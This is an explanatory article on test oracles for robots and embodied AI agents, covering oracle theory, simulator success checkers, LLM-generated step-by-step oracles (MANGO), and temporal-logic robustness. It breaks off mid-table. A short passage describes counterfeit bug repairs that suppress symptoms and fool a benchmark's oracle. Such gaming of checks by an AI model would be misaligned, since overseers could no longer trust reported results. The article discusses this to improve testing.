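# Test oracles for embodied agents: where the expected behaviour comes from and how deviation from it is measured

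## What a test oracle is, and why robots make one hard to write

A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether what a system did in a test was correct. For a calculator given 2 + 2, the oracle can simply check that the display shows 4. A robot told to store a bottle in the fridge could do so through countless different sequences of arm movements, so nobody can write down the correct one in advance, and the oracle has to use a looser criterion than a single right answer.

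*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1981 Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness", and said it could be a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or an informal statement of requirements. Michael Bolton, a software tester who quotes that passage on DevelopSense, thinks the word "correctness" is too strong. Output is correct only relative to some model or principle, the reference may be out of date, and a calculator that prints the right answer in white on a white background has still gone wrong. Bolton prefers to call an oracle a means of recognising a problem. This weaker definition suits robots well, because their testers can often point to something that went wrong without being able to say exactly what should have happened.

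The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining such a procedure. Elaine Weyuker's classic 1982 example is the "non-testable" program, which someone writes because the answer is unknown. A tester can still sometimes spot a mistake, such as a cosine of 4.2. Davis and Weyuker proposed working around the problem with a pseudo-oracle, a second program that other people write independently for the same job. Any disagreement between the two programs exposes a fault in one of them. Barr and colleagues observed that researchers had spent nearly four decades learning to generate test inputs automatically but had paid much less attention to judging outputs, which left judging as the bottleneck.

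Barr and colleagues sort 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle's information comes from. Specified oracles (317 publications) judge behaviour against a formal specification, such as a state machine or an assertion in the code. Derived oracles (245) take their standard from another artefact: an earlier version of the program, its documentation, records of past runs, or a relation between several outputs, such as $e^{a} \cdot e^{-a} = 1$, which must hold whatever the value of $e^{a}$. Implicit oracles (76) need no knowledge of what the program is for, because they detect only things that are wrong in almost any program, like a crash or a deadlock. The remaining 56 publications look for ways to reduce the effort of the human oracle, the person who has to judge when no automatic oracle is available. Barr and colleagues concede that the categories are not sharply separated, since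 relations between outputs could count as specified, and a crash may be just what the user of a crash-finding tool wants.

### The systems under test

An embodied agent is an AI system with a physical or simulated body. It perceives its surroundings through sensors and moves to change them or its position in them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives home service robots and guides for visually impaired people as examples, and a mistake by either can hurt someone. A rollout is one complete run of an agent on one task, including its states and actions. Much of the testing takes place in a simulator, which is cheaper and safer than a real kitchen. The simulator also stores the exact position of every object, which helps whoever writes the oracle. Information that the oracle may use but the agent cannot see is called privileged information.

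A vision-and-language navigation agent follows written directions through a building it does not know. A typical instruction is to go from the kitchen to the living room and then through a green door into a bedroom. The agent has only the view from where it stands, and at each step it moves forward or turns. Chen and colleagues treat such an agent as a chain of four capabilities, in which it uses perception to recognise the green door, memory to record what it has passed, planning to lay out a route and decision to select the next move. The rollout fails if the agent stops too far from the target or runs out of steps.

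A vision-language-action model is a single model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes its control loop. The model receives the current images, the instruction and readings of the robot's posture, and outputs a chunk of the next $h$ actions. The robot carries them out and the loop repeats, producing a trajectory of positions and orientations for the robot's gripper. The model ordinarily produces no separate map or list of recognised objects for a tester to inspect, so the oracle has to work from the robot's motion and what happened to the objects in the room.

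### From expected output to verdict

Chen and colleagues build their oracles in two moves. They obtain an expected output from prior knowledge and from the state of the run, and then they define a metric for how far the actual output deviates from it. Most oracles for embodied agents fit that pattern once a threshold turns the deviation into a verdict:

$$y^{*} = E(K, s), \qquad \text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } d(y, y^{*}) \le \theta \\ \text{fail} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

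$K$ is the prior knowledge, and $s$ is the execution state, which covers what is true of the agent and its surroundings at a given step and what happened before that step. $E$ is the procedure that derives the expected output $y^{*}$ from $K$ and $s$. The actual output is $y$, the deviation measure is $d$, and the threshold is $\theta$. If several outputs are acceptable, $y^{*}$ is a set and $d$ is the distance from $y$ to its nearest member. If the expectation is a condition, $d$ is 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it does not, and $\theta$ is 0.

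For the instruction "store the bottle in the fridge", $K$ contains the meaning of the words and common knowledge about fridges, such as that the inside is the space behind the door. At the end of the rollout, $s$ contains the position of the fridge, the angle of its door and whether the gripper still holds anything. $K$ and $s$ together give $y^{*}$, the region of space inside this particular fridge, which may stand somewhere else in the next test scene. The actual output $y$ is the bottle's final position, and $d$ is its distance from that region. With $\theta$ at zero, only a bottle inside the fridge passes. This is much like a success checker, the rule in a benchmark that reads the simulator state and reports whether the task is done, but checkers usually return a plain yes or no instead of a distance.

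The execution state matters more when the oracle judges a run that is still under way. Valle and colleagues break the same instruction into opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it inside and closing the fridge. The robot should open the door if it is shut, but once the door is open, another attempt to open it is at best a waste of time. The expected output changes with the state of the door, even though the knowledge about fridges stays the same.

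What counts as $y$ depends on what the tester wants to judge. Chen and colleagues reserve "error" for a capability whose output deviates from the expected one, and "failure" for a task that the agent did not complete. A robot that misreads the label on the bottle has made a perception error, but if it still stores the bottle, there is no failure. A failure alone also gives little information about the error behind it. In examples from Valle and colleagues, the robot cannot open the fridge, drops the bottle on the way, or tries to put the bottle in before opening the door. A check of the final state returns "fail" for all three.

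The verdict may also be wrong. A false pass is given to a rollout that did not fulfil the instruction, and a false failure to one that did. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these phantom successes and silent failures. In one of its examples, the robot should shake a bottle, but the checker reports success once the bottle is 3 cm off the table. In another, the robot picks up one bottle with each arm, as instructed, but fails because the checker also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls the same two errors misses and false alarms, which are older terms from decision theory.

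Barr and colleagues have a formal version. Let $D(a)$ mean that the oracle accepts behaviour $a$, and let $G(a)$ mean that $a$ really is correct, according to an imaginary oracle that is always right. Then

$$D \text{ is sound if } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a), \qquad D \text{ is complete if } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a).$$

A sound oracle gives no false passes, and a complete oracle gives no false failures. Either property is trivial to get alone, since an oracle that fails every rollout is sound and one that passes every rollout is complete. An error rate in one direction therefore means very little without the other. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) grades repairs to robot navigation software by running the repaired code on a simulated robot, and in an audit its oracle behaved much like one that passes everything. It accepted all 5 of the correct repairs that Tuzikov had set aside for the purpose, but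 it also accepted all 11 counterfeit repairs, which suppressed the symptom and left the defect in place.

Nobody has the ground-truth oracle $G$ for a robot. Song and colleagues replace it with a person who reads the instruction, looks at the scene and decides whether the robot has done the task. The person judges only the state at which the benchmark gives its verdict, regardless of what the robot might have done next. Barr and colleagues allow that one could treat a human judge as correct by definition, but this would make correctness subjective.

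### Why the robot case is hard

Ordinary software often comes with tests that its maintainers wrote. Tuzikov points out that these tests give a benchmark a ready-made oracle that is deterministic and returns either pass or fail. Robot software generally lacks such an oracle. ROBUST, a collection of real bugs in systems that run on the Robot Operating System (ROS, a widely used software framework for robots), contains 156 runtime bugs, and only 15 of them have a test that exercises them. The collection covers systems from 2010 to 2018. Tuzikov knows of no similar count for ROS 2, the current generation.

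A test oracle for a robot is hard to write mainly because a task can be done correctly in many ways. The robot may take the bottle with either hand, approach from either side and use any shelf. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that operate computer programs. A check that compares a run with one recording fails valid alternatives, while a check loose enough to accept them may miss a run that skipped an essential step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued". Both papers are about software agents, whose actions are discrete clicks and commands. A robot arm's path can vary continuously, so the number of acceptable runs is infinite, and Tuzikov describes an envelope of behaviours rather than a single correct trace.

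Testers must also choose numerical limits for continuous quantities such as speed and distance. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a restaurant robot starts in the kitchen with a map and receives the coordinates of Table 3. It must plan a collision-free path, avoid obstacles that appear on the way, never exceed 0.8 m/s, stop within 0.3 m of the table and signal that it has finished. A robot that stops 0.31 m away fails, though no guest would notice the difference. But loosening a limit is not always safe. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025) warns that in a domain like driving, even an extremely small violation can have severe consequences. The right tolerance depends on what the robot is carrying and who is standing nearby, and the instruction to the robot specifies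 neither.

Both the agent and the oracle observe only part of what happens. The correct expected output depends on what the agent's cameras could have shown it, so walking past a bottle hidden behind a box may not be an error. The oracle has access to more, but it also records only a selection. Tuzikov expresses this limit formally. If $\sigma$ is the full state of the system and $o = \pi(\sigma)$ is the part that the oracle records, then any rule written over $o$ gives the same verdict to two behaviours with the same $\pi(\sigma)$. This happened with one of the counterfeit repairs, for a bug in the setting that controls how often the robot's software refreshes its estimates of where it is. The counterfeit accepted a new value, reported success and stored the value in a variable that nothing reads. The software then refreshed at the wrong interval, but the robot drove no differently, and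 the oracle had recorded only the driving. A stricter threshold would not have caught the counterfeit, so the oracle needs to record more.

Chur and colleagues report that sensor noise and small hardware differences change the outcome under nominally identical inputs, and that even simulators give different results on different machines. A single verdict on a robot is therefore more like a random sample than a repeatable unit-test result, and Tuzikov runs three episodes per mission before deciding. The surroundings may also change during a run. *MetaSpace* (2026) attributes the oracle problem for embodied agents to these changes, because the agent has to replan its route as conditions develop, and the route expected at the start of the test can be obsolete halfway through.

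The last difficulty is that an instruction can leave requirements unstated. "Store the bottle in the fridge" does not mention the door. Valle and colleagues include closing it in their list of steps, and most people would agree that a bottle in an open fridge is not properly stored. When Song and colleagues repair a faulty checker, they remove every condition that the instruction does not state, and a literal reading of that rule would let the open door pass. Both approaches are reasonable, but relying on common sense in $K$ risks failing robots for things nobody asked for, and keeping to the text risks passing robots that no owner would be happy with. Valle and colleagues assume that the instruction conveys the goal and the constraints that matter, and they exclude ambiguous instructions from their study, although real users will give them.

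### How robot testers cope now

Chur and colleagues mapped 247 papers on robot testing onto the concepts of the software-testing standards. They conclude that the field handles the oracle problem by relying on models, scenarios and properties. In model-based testing, someone writes down the required behaviour, often as a state machine, and the model supplies the expected output. This is Barr's specified oracle, and it shifts the work to building the model, which Chur and colleagues call a complex and challenging task. A scenario describes a flow of events and what the robot should do in it, including when things go wrong. A property is a statement that must hold in every run. For the restaurant robot, one property is that the commanded speed never exceeds 0.8 m/s, and another is that every message announcing the start of a delivery is later followed by one reporting completion or failure.

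Properties are attractive because the tester doesn't have to specify a correct route or motion. But they cover only part of the expected behaviour, sometimes only a small part. A robot that delivers the soup to the wrong table at a safe speed satisfies the speed property, and so does a robot that never moves. Tuzikov encountered this problem because a "repair" that sets the velocity to zero trivially satisfies the requirement of no collisions. The benchmark therefore also has to check that the robot can still do what it could do before.

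Implicit oracles take even less work to write. Fuzz testing, which feeds a system large numbers of random or semi-random inputs, can rely on detecting crashes and timeouts, though some robot fuzzers also check physical rules. It is hard to say how much a crash detector misses, but results from *RoboBugBench* are suggestive. Frontier language models trying to repair its bugs succeeded on 66.7% of the cases where the oracle checked only that the software kept running, and on 22.2% of those where it checked what the robot did. The gap may arise because crashes are easier to repair, but a more lenient oracle would also produce it.

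Chur and colleagues counted 47 papers on test design that treat the system as a black box, 21 of them with models and 16 with scenarios. Another 41 describe field tests, often ad hoc, and only 2 use the internal structure of the code. These counts are rough, since two reviewers screening the same titles agreed on half of them. The survey found no robotics paper on boundary value analysis, the standard technique of testing just inside and just outside a limit, even though robot requirements are full of limits like 0.3 m and 0.8 m/s. It also found that testers commonly pick difficult cases from experience and do most testing late, on the whole robot, where it is hardest to tell which component was at fault.

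People still do much of the judging. *VISOR* (2026), which proposes using a vision-language model to judge robot videos, describes assessing robot behaviour as manual and therefore time-consuming. ROBUST, a bug collection, reports that detection of its 115 system-level bugs "relies heavily on human oracles" and leaves automating it as an open problem.

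## Checking the goal and the steps towards it in simulator state

Benchmarks for simulated robots usually check success with predicates, which are functions that take one or two objects, read the simulator state and return true or false. For example, In(bowl, drawer) is true when the bowl is inside the drawer, and Close(drawer) is true when the drawer is shut. A success checker combines a few predicates, and a rollout passes if all of them are true.

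### Writing a goal as predicates

*LIBERO* (2023) presented a benchmark for robots that keep learning new manipulation tasks over their lifetime. One part of it, LIBERO-10, consists of ten household tasks with several steps each, and researchers now often use it to evaluate vision-language-action models. In one of the tasks the robot must put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close it. The specification file for this task, which Valle and colleagues reproduce, contains two conditions:

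$$\text{goal}(s) = \text{In}(\text{bowl}, \text{bottom region}; s) \,\wedge\, \text{Close}(\text{bottom drawer}; s).$$

The file and the definitions of the predicates are the prior knowledge $K$ here.

The cabinet has three drawers, so the file has to specify which one is meant, as well as what "it" refers to. The benchmark's developers make these decisions by hand for every task, and sometimes they add a condition that the instruction does not mention. *WorldFailBench* (2026) lists the success criteria of LIBERO-10, where a robot that has to put two moka pots on the stove succeeds only if the stove also stays on.

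Each predicate also depends on a geometric test. In *$\gamma$-Scape* (2026), a simulated world for mobile robots, an object is on a surface if the horizontal centre of its bounding box lies within the surface's outline and its lowest point is no more than 3 cm below the surface. The test has no upper height limit and does not require contact, so by itself it would accept a cup that the robot is carrying a metre above the table. For placements, *$\gamma$-Scape* also requires that neither hand holds the object, and it measures how far the object moves in the half second after release. The test for "inside" uses the object's centre of mass, so a ladle can count as inside a drawer while its handle sticks out. A drawer counts as open or closed depending on how far its joint has travelled between its two end positions.

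*From Reasoning to Action* (2026), which tests frontier AI models on LIBERO-10, describes how LIBERO's checker evaluates the goal after every control step. The rollout ends as a success at the first state that satisfies the goal, even if the robot still has actions to carry out. The check therefore can't detect whether that state would have lasted, for example whether a closed drawer would have rolled open again a moment later.

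### What the final state cannot show

Valle and colleagues describe a rollout in which a robot had to store a bottle in a cabinet. The robot put the bottle down outside the open cabinet, then closed the door, which pushed the bottle in. The benchmark's checker returned a pass because the bottle was inside and the cabinet was closed. In an earlier study, the same group had found many successful rollouts in which the robot dropped the object next to the door and the closing door pushed it inside.

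That pass is false if "put the bottle in the cabinet" describes an action, as Valle and colleagues take it to, because the robot never performed that action. If the instruction describes only a result, the robot achieved it, and a person who looked only at the last frame would see nothing wrong. A practical reason to agree with Valle and colleagues is that the success depended on where the bottle happened to land. Had it landed a few centimetres further to the side, the door would have missed it or knocked it over, so the pass is poor evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

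When a rollout fails, some checkers return a little more than the verdict. BEHAVIOR's *predicate_goal*, for example, lists which predicates hold and which do not. For a failed fridge task, this list could show that the door is closed and the bottle is not inside, but not whether the robot had ever picked the bottle up.

### Defining a step-by-step oracle

A step-by-step oracle checks each part of a task and the order of the parts. Valle and colleagues, who call it a fine-grained oracle, start by decomposing the instruction $I$ into atomic tasks, which are small reusable operations with the objects as parameters:

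$$D(I) = \langle a_1(\theta_1), \ldots, a_n(\theta_n) \rangle.$$

The four steps of the fridge task become Open(Fridge), Pick(Bottle), Place(Bottle, Fridge) and Close(Fridge). Every atomic task has its own small oracle $O_{a_i}$, which reads a state and returns pass or fail. The one for Open(Fridge) tests whether the door is open, and the one for Pick(Bottle) tests whether the robot is holding the bottle. Two symbols then express the order. $A \prec B$ means that the robot must complete $A$ before $B$ begins, and $A \parallel B$ means that the order is free. The oracle for the fridge task is

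$$O_F = (O_{\text{Open}} \parallel O_{\text{Pick}}) \prec O_{\text{Place}} \prec O_{\text{Close}}.$$

The oracle does not set an order for opening the door and taking the bottle, so a robot with two arms may do both at the same time, and a robot with one arm can do them in either order.

No single state can satisfy all four conditions, since the fridge would have to be open and closed at once. The oracle has to find them at different moments of the rollout $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$. One way to write this out is that the rollout passes if there are times $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ such that

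$$O_{a_i}(s_{t_i}) = \text{pass for every } i, \qquad t_i < t_j \text{ whenever } a_i \prec a_j.$$

If no such times exist, the oracle can report the first step it could not match, which a final-state checker cannot do.

In a task with two objects, such as putting a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket, the robot must pick up each can before placing it, but it may start with either. The four steps have 24 possible orders. Six of them satisfy these constraints, and a robot with one gripper can carry out only two of those six. An oracle that required the soup first would wrongly fail one of the two.

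The formula above can accept a faulty rollout, as the example of the bottle and the cabinet door shows. The door pushes the bottle inside as it swings shut, and the bottle is probably inside slightly before the door is fully closed, so "placed" comes before "closed" and the order looks correct. To reject the rollout, the oracle must check where the bottle was when the door *started* to move, as the wording of $\prec$ requires, or find some other step that went wrong. But the atomic oracles test for the effects of an action, not its start. Valle and colleagues report that their oracles did catch such cases, but this result depends on implementation details that the notation does not specify.

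Another consequence is that a completed step stays complete. If the bottle falls out of the fridge after the robot places it there, the four times still exist and the rollout passes, whereas a final-state checker would have failed it. Valle and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles need extra monitoring to detect repeated drops or to check that a condition continues to hold. Rules with time bounds are usually used for this. Adding the original goal as a last condition would be an easy partial remedy.

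Checking extra steps can also cause false failures. An oracle that requires the robot to pick up the bowl will fail a robot that slides it over the edge of the table into the open drawer, although the instruction doesn't require lifting. The errors of separate checks also add up. If each of four atomic oracles wrongly fails a correct step 2% of the time, independently of the others, the whole oracle fails a correct rollout with probability $1 - 0.98^4$, or about 8%.

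### Generating the oracles with language models

Somebody has to write these steps and conditions for every task, and a benchmark can contain hundreds of tasks. Formats also differ between benchmarks. LIBERO keeps its goals in separate specification files, while RoboCasa Humanoid Tabletop, a set of 24 household tasks for a humanoid robot, defines them in its Python code. Valle and colleagues' system, MANGO, uses language models to generate step-by-step oracles from the written instructions.

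A generator model proposes a draft, and several assessors, which are small and fast language models, each examine one property of it. A judge, a slower model suited to reasoning, reads the draft and the assessors' reports, then accepts the draft or returns it with corrections. Valle and colleagues compared five candidates for the generator and chose Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model specialised in reasoning about physical scenes. The assessors and the judge are also Gemini models, which may limit how much the review can catch, because related models could misunderstand the task in the same way.

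MANGO first builds a library of atomic tasks from a set of instructions. Each entry has a description, its parameters, and the conditions before and after the task. One assessor checks for entries that combine several operations, another for entries that a more general one already covers, and a third for duplicates under different names. In a printed example, the judge rejects a library with a "put" operation because picking up and placing should be separate operations. A search for the smallest sufficient set found that about three of the ten LIBERO-10 instructions, or three to four of the 24 from RoboCasa, were enough to produce an equivalent library.

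Next, MANGO writes an oracle for each atomic task, using only functions the simulator provides. An assessor called the Oracle Hacker tries to find states for which the oracle would give the wrong result. One draft for picking up an object tested only whether the object was above a certain height. The Oracle Hacker flagged that the object could pass this test if something knocked it upwards without the robot holding it. The final oracle for the soup task also requires contact between the object and the gripper.

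The last stage takes a particular instruction, the two libraries and a list of the objects in the scene, and composes the complete oracle. Assessors check the order of the steps, the condition attached to each step, and whether every object in the oracle exists in the scene. A validator written in ordinary code checks that the simulator can parse and run the result. In the soup and tomato sauce example, the first draft contained the names of the atomic oracles instead of the conditions. The judge sent back the missing expressions, including `in(alphabet_soup_1, basket_1)`, and the next version was complete. MANGO allows up to 25 rounds of checking and revision in this stage, and up to 10 in the earlier stages.

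The output format has only two levels. An oracle is a list of steps, each step is a list of actions, and both lists can be ordered or unordered. This is enough for the fridge task and the two cans. Putting two bottles in a fridge and then closing it would take a third level, if the oracle is to allow the bottles in either order and still require the robot to pick up each one before placing it.

### How many of the generated oracles run

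Valle and colleagues ran MANGO ten times on each benchmark and measured executability, the share of generated oracles that the simulator can run. They compared MANGO with a single model that goes through the same three stages in one pass, without assessors or a judge, and with a version of the system built from open-source models.

| | LIBERO-10 | RoboCasa Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| MANGO | 0.79 | 0.93 |
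| MANGO with open-source models | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Single model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Single open-source model | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the failures came from passing a wrong argument to a simulator function. For example, the function that tests whether one object is on another takes the name of a region of the supporting object, but the models often supplied the name of the supporting object itself.

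Much of MANGO's advantage over the single model comes from the validator, not from having models review each other. When Valle and colleagues removed the validator but kept every assessor and judge, executability fell to 0.47 on LIBERO-10 and 0.04 on RoboCasa. The language models reviewing the oracles evidently could not tell whether an oracle would run. The validator was not sufficient either, because executability on RoboCasa fell to 0.01 when they kept it but removed the library of atomic oracles.

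Executability can also rise because the oracles check less. Without the library of atomic tasks, it rose to 0.99 on LIBERO-10, but most of those oracles left out the intermediate steps they were meant to check. They tested little more than the final outcome, which is easier to write correctly. The problem showed up in the oracles' textual similarity to hand-written ones, which fell from 0.91 to 0.69.

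### Agreement with the benchmarks' checkers

To test the 303 oracles that ran, Valle and colleagues selected ten recorded rollouts for each of the 34 tasks. They aimed for four successes and six failures per task, with the failures spread over the early, middle and late parts of the rollout. They then ran each oracle on its task ten times, starting from the recorded situations. The simulator could not restore the situation in 216 cases, which left 2,814 runs.

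The generated oracle and the benchmark's own checker gave the same verdict on 91% of the runs. They differed on 8 of 790 runs on LIBERO-10 and on 255 of 2,024 on RoboCasa. The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the benchmarks' checkers marked 63% of the runs as failures, so an oracle that failed every run would have reached 63% agreement. The runs are also not independent. Up to ten oracles for the same task are tested on the same ten situations, so one unusual situation can produce ten disagreements.

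### Finding the step that failed

Valle and colleagues used videos of the runs to check which step had failed, a better reference than the checkers. They watched 336 runs that both oracles had marked as failures, noted the first step that went wrong in each, and compared it with the step that the generated oracle reported. The two matched in all 96 runs on LIBERO-10 and in 70% of the 240 on RoboCasa, or 78% overall.

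Accuracy was much lower in the first attempt. Valle and colleagues give it as 0.50, although the breakdown in their appendix shows 0.50 for LIBERO-10 alone, 0.35 for RoboCasa and 0.39 overall. From the videos, they found two faulty simulator functions. LIBERO's function for checking whether an object is "up" compared the object's height with a threshold measured from the ground. In some scenes that threshold was lower than the table, so a can standing untouched on the table counted as lifted. The pick-up oracle for the soup requires the can to be up and in contact with the gripper, so with this fault, touching the can was enough to complete the step. If the robot then failed to lift the can, the oracle would report the placing step as the first failure. In RoboCasa, the function that measures the distance between the robot and an object did not use the centre of the hand correctly. After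 repairing both functions, they repeated all the runs.

They did not change MANGO, so the repair was legitimate, but they found the faults by watching the same kind of video they later used for scoring. A tester who adopts MANGO on a new simulator without labelling any videos might be working with the equivalent of the 0.39 and would see little sign of this in the verdicts. Overall agreement with the benchmarks' checkers was already 88% before the repair.

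On RoboCasa, the oracles still report the wrong step in three out of ten runs. Valle and colleagues attribute this mostly to grasping and releasing, which the simulator's functions only partly capture. For instance, when an object sticks to the robot's hand, it is hard to tell from the state whether the robot failed to release it or failed to place it.

### The 263 disagreements

In 166 of the 263 disagreements, the generated oracle returned a fail and the benchmark's checker returned a pass. The other 97 were the reverse. Valle and colleagues inspected all of them and concluded that inaccurate simulator functions caused most of them and MANGO itself caused fewer, but their counts only partly support this.

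The eight disagreements on LIBERO-10 are split evenly between Tasks 4 and 7. Valle and colleagues trace them to oracles that checked the wrong object to see if it was closed. Only one of the ten generation runs produced an executable oracle for Task 4, which involves the black bowl and the drawer, and that oracle failed every rollout that the benchmark had passed. The explanation fits Task 7 less well, because that task is to put a mug on a plate and a pudding next to it, which doesn't require closing anything.

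On RoboCasa, the generated oracles failed 158 runs that the checker passed. In 85 of these, from Tasks 17, 18, 20 and 22, the oracles called functions with the wrong arguments, which is a generation error. Valle and colleagues attribute another 38, from Tasks 10, 12 and 14, to the simulator's physics. Tasks 4, 5 and 6 contain the cases that support using step-by-step oracles, including the one where the door pushed the bottle in. The text reports 48 such cases, but the results for the three tasks show only 25 disagreements of this kind. Ten more, in Tasks 7, 9 and 19, are unexplained. Going by the results for each task, MANGO was wrong in more than half of the 158 verdicts, and in at most 25 it caught a failure that the benchmark had missed.

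Even the 25 are not entirely reliable, since the same tasks had only 3 before the distance function was repaired. The repaired function may have allowed the oracles to detect that the hand was not holding the bottle, or it may be too strict and reject some proper grasps. The inspection did find real procedural failures, but with counts of 48 and 25, it is hard to say how many.

The generated oracle passed the remaining 97 runs and the checker failed them, all on RoboCasa. In 48 of them, all from Task 19, the robot put an object into a container and the object bounced out. The generated oracle had already registered the placement, while the checker found the object outside. In the other 49, from seven tasks, objects tended to stick to the robot's hand. Valle and colleagues attribute both problems to the simulator's physics. They consider their own oracle correct about the bouncing objects,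 because in reality the objects would have stayed in the container.

Simulators sometimes move objects in ways that real physics would not. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, recorded every physics step of rollouts on five benchmarks and looked for objects that suddenly moved faster than the robot's contact or gravity could explain. In one rollout on RoboTwin 2.0, a robot released a can inside a basket, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one physics step. The physics engine had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket wall, so it pushed the two apart. The benchmark recorded a failure. On five tasks with containers or stacked bowls, one robot model succeeded in 89 of 100 rollouts with the original engine and in 98 of 100 with a repaired one. Zhou and colleagues also found objects that stuck to an open gripper on another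 benchmark, RoboLab.

But on RoboCasa they found an unexplained jump in only 5 of 300 rollouts, and no object exceeded 1.6 m/s. They tested the kitchen tasks with a different robot model, so the humanoid tasks could be worse, and one badly modelled container would be enough to make the Task 19 results unreliable. On that task, the generated oracles passed 48 of the 58 runs that the checker failed, and these 48 disagreements might come from as few as five starting situations. The oracles would also have passed these runs if the robot had dropped the object from too high or knocked it out with its hand. Only a record of the forces and contacts, like the one Zhou and colleagues keep, could separate these explanations.

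### What agreement with a fallible checker proves

Valle and colleagues use the benchmarks' checkers as their reference because the developers wrote them by hand, and they assume that the checkers are largely correct. However, Song and colleagues found that checkers in three benchmarks passed some failed runs and failed some successful ones. They also cite a manual audit that found 22 bugs in the checkers of several other benchmarks, including LIBERO.

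Agreement with an imperfect reference still limits how wrong an oracle can be. Let $\Delta(A, B)$ be the share of runs on which $A$ and $B$ give different verdicts. Let $F$ be the generated oracle, $C$ the benchmark's checker and $G$ the imaginary oracle that is always right. Then

$$|\Delta(C, G) - \Delta(F, C)| \;\le\; \Delta(F, G) \;\le\; \Delta(C, G) + \Delta(F, C).$$

The 263 disagreements make $\Delta(F, C)$ about 9.3%. If the checkers were wrong on 5% of the runs, a figure chosen only for illustration, the generated oracles would be wrong on between 4.3% and 14.3%. With the same agreement rate, they could be wrong slightly less often than the checkers or nearly three times as often.

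Perfect agreement is the wrong target. If $\Delta(F, C)$ were zero, the generated step-by-step oracle would repeat every error of the final-state checker and would be useful only for finding the failed step. The oracle's agreement score goes down each time it correctly fails a robot that let the door push the bottle in.

Errors that both oracles make are harder to find, because they count as agreement. The generated oracles and the hand-written checkers both call the simulator's functions, so if "in" is true for a bottle that hangs halfway out of the drawer, both will pass it. Valle and colleagues examined the disagreements and 336 of the runs that both oracles marked as failures, but any shared false passes would be among the 884 runs that both passed. Having people watch a sample of those runs would be the most informative addition to the study.

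Valle and colleagues conclude that generated oracles can potentially replace the hand-written checkers, with some human verification. Their results better support using the two together. The checker already exists, and the generated oracle can show where a failed rollout went wrong, although it does this less reliably on RoboCasa than on LIBERO-10, where it does well. A person should watch the video of any rollout on which the two disagree.

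## Requirements written as formulas over time

A robot can store the bottle in the fridge, with every step in the right order, and still come dangerously close to a child on the way. To catch this, an oracle has to check the distance between the robot and the child at every moment of the rollout. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on how measured quantities like this distance behave over time. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004, building on the temporal logics that computer scientists already used to specify software.

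A signal is a quantity recorded over time, such as the robot's speed or its distance from the nearest person. An STL predicate compares a signal with a number, so it is true or false at each moment. "And", "or" and "not" combine predicates in the usual way, and three more operators deal with time:

- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "always": $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now.
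- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "eventually": $\varphi$ holds at one or more moments in that interval.
- $\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$, "until": $\varphi_2$ becomes true at some moment in the interval, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every moment before that.

"Never come within 0.5 m of a person" and "reach the dock within 60 s" become

$$\varphi_1 = G_{[0,60]}\,(d_{\text{person}} \ge 0.5), \qquad \varphi_2 = F_{[0,60]}\,(d_{\text{dock}} \le 0.1).$$

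In these translations, "never" covers the 60 seconds of the test, and "reach" means a distance of at most 0.1 m, a figure that the English sentence doesn't contain. "Keep the tray level until you reach the dock" needs the third operator, for example $(\text{tilt} \le 5°)\;U_{[0,60]}\;(d_{\text{dock}} \le 0.1)$.

The operators can also be nested. $F_{[0,60]}\,G_{[0,5]}\,\text{In(bottle, fridge)}$ requires the bottle to be inside at some moment and to stay there for the next five seconds, so a placement does not count if the bottle falls straight out. Nested "eventually" operators can express the step orders that Valle and colleagues check.

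### From a yes or no to a margin

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, began with two signals that both satisfy the rule that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. One satisfies the rule so narrowly that a little noise would break it. They defined a number called robustness to tell such signals apart. Their definition was for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler (2010) restated it for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*.

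The robustness of a predicate is its margin. For $d \ge 0.5$ it is $d - 0.5$, and for $d \le 0.1$ it is $0.1 - d$. The value of a longer formula follows from the values of its parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2, t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, t)\big)\\
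\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]} \varphi_2, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2, t'),\, \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t')} \rho(\varphi_1, t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a robot drives to its dock past a person, and the test records both distances every ten seconds:

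| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
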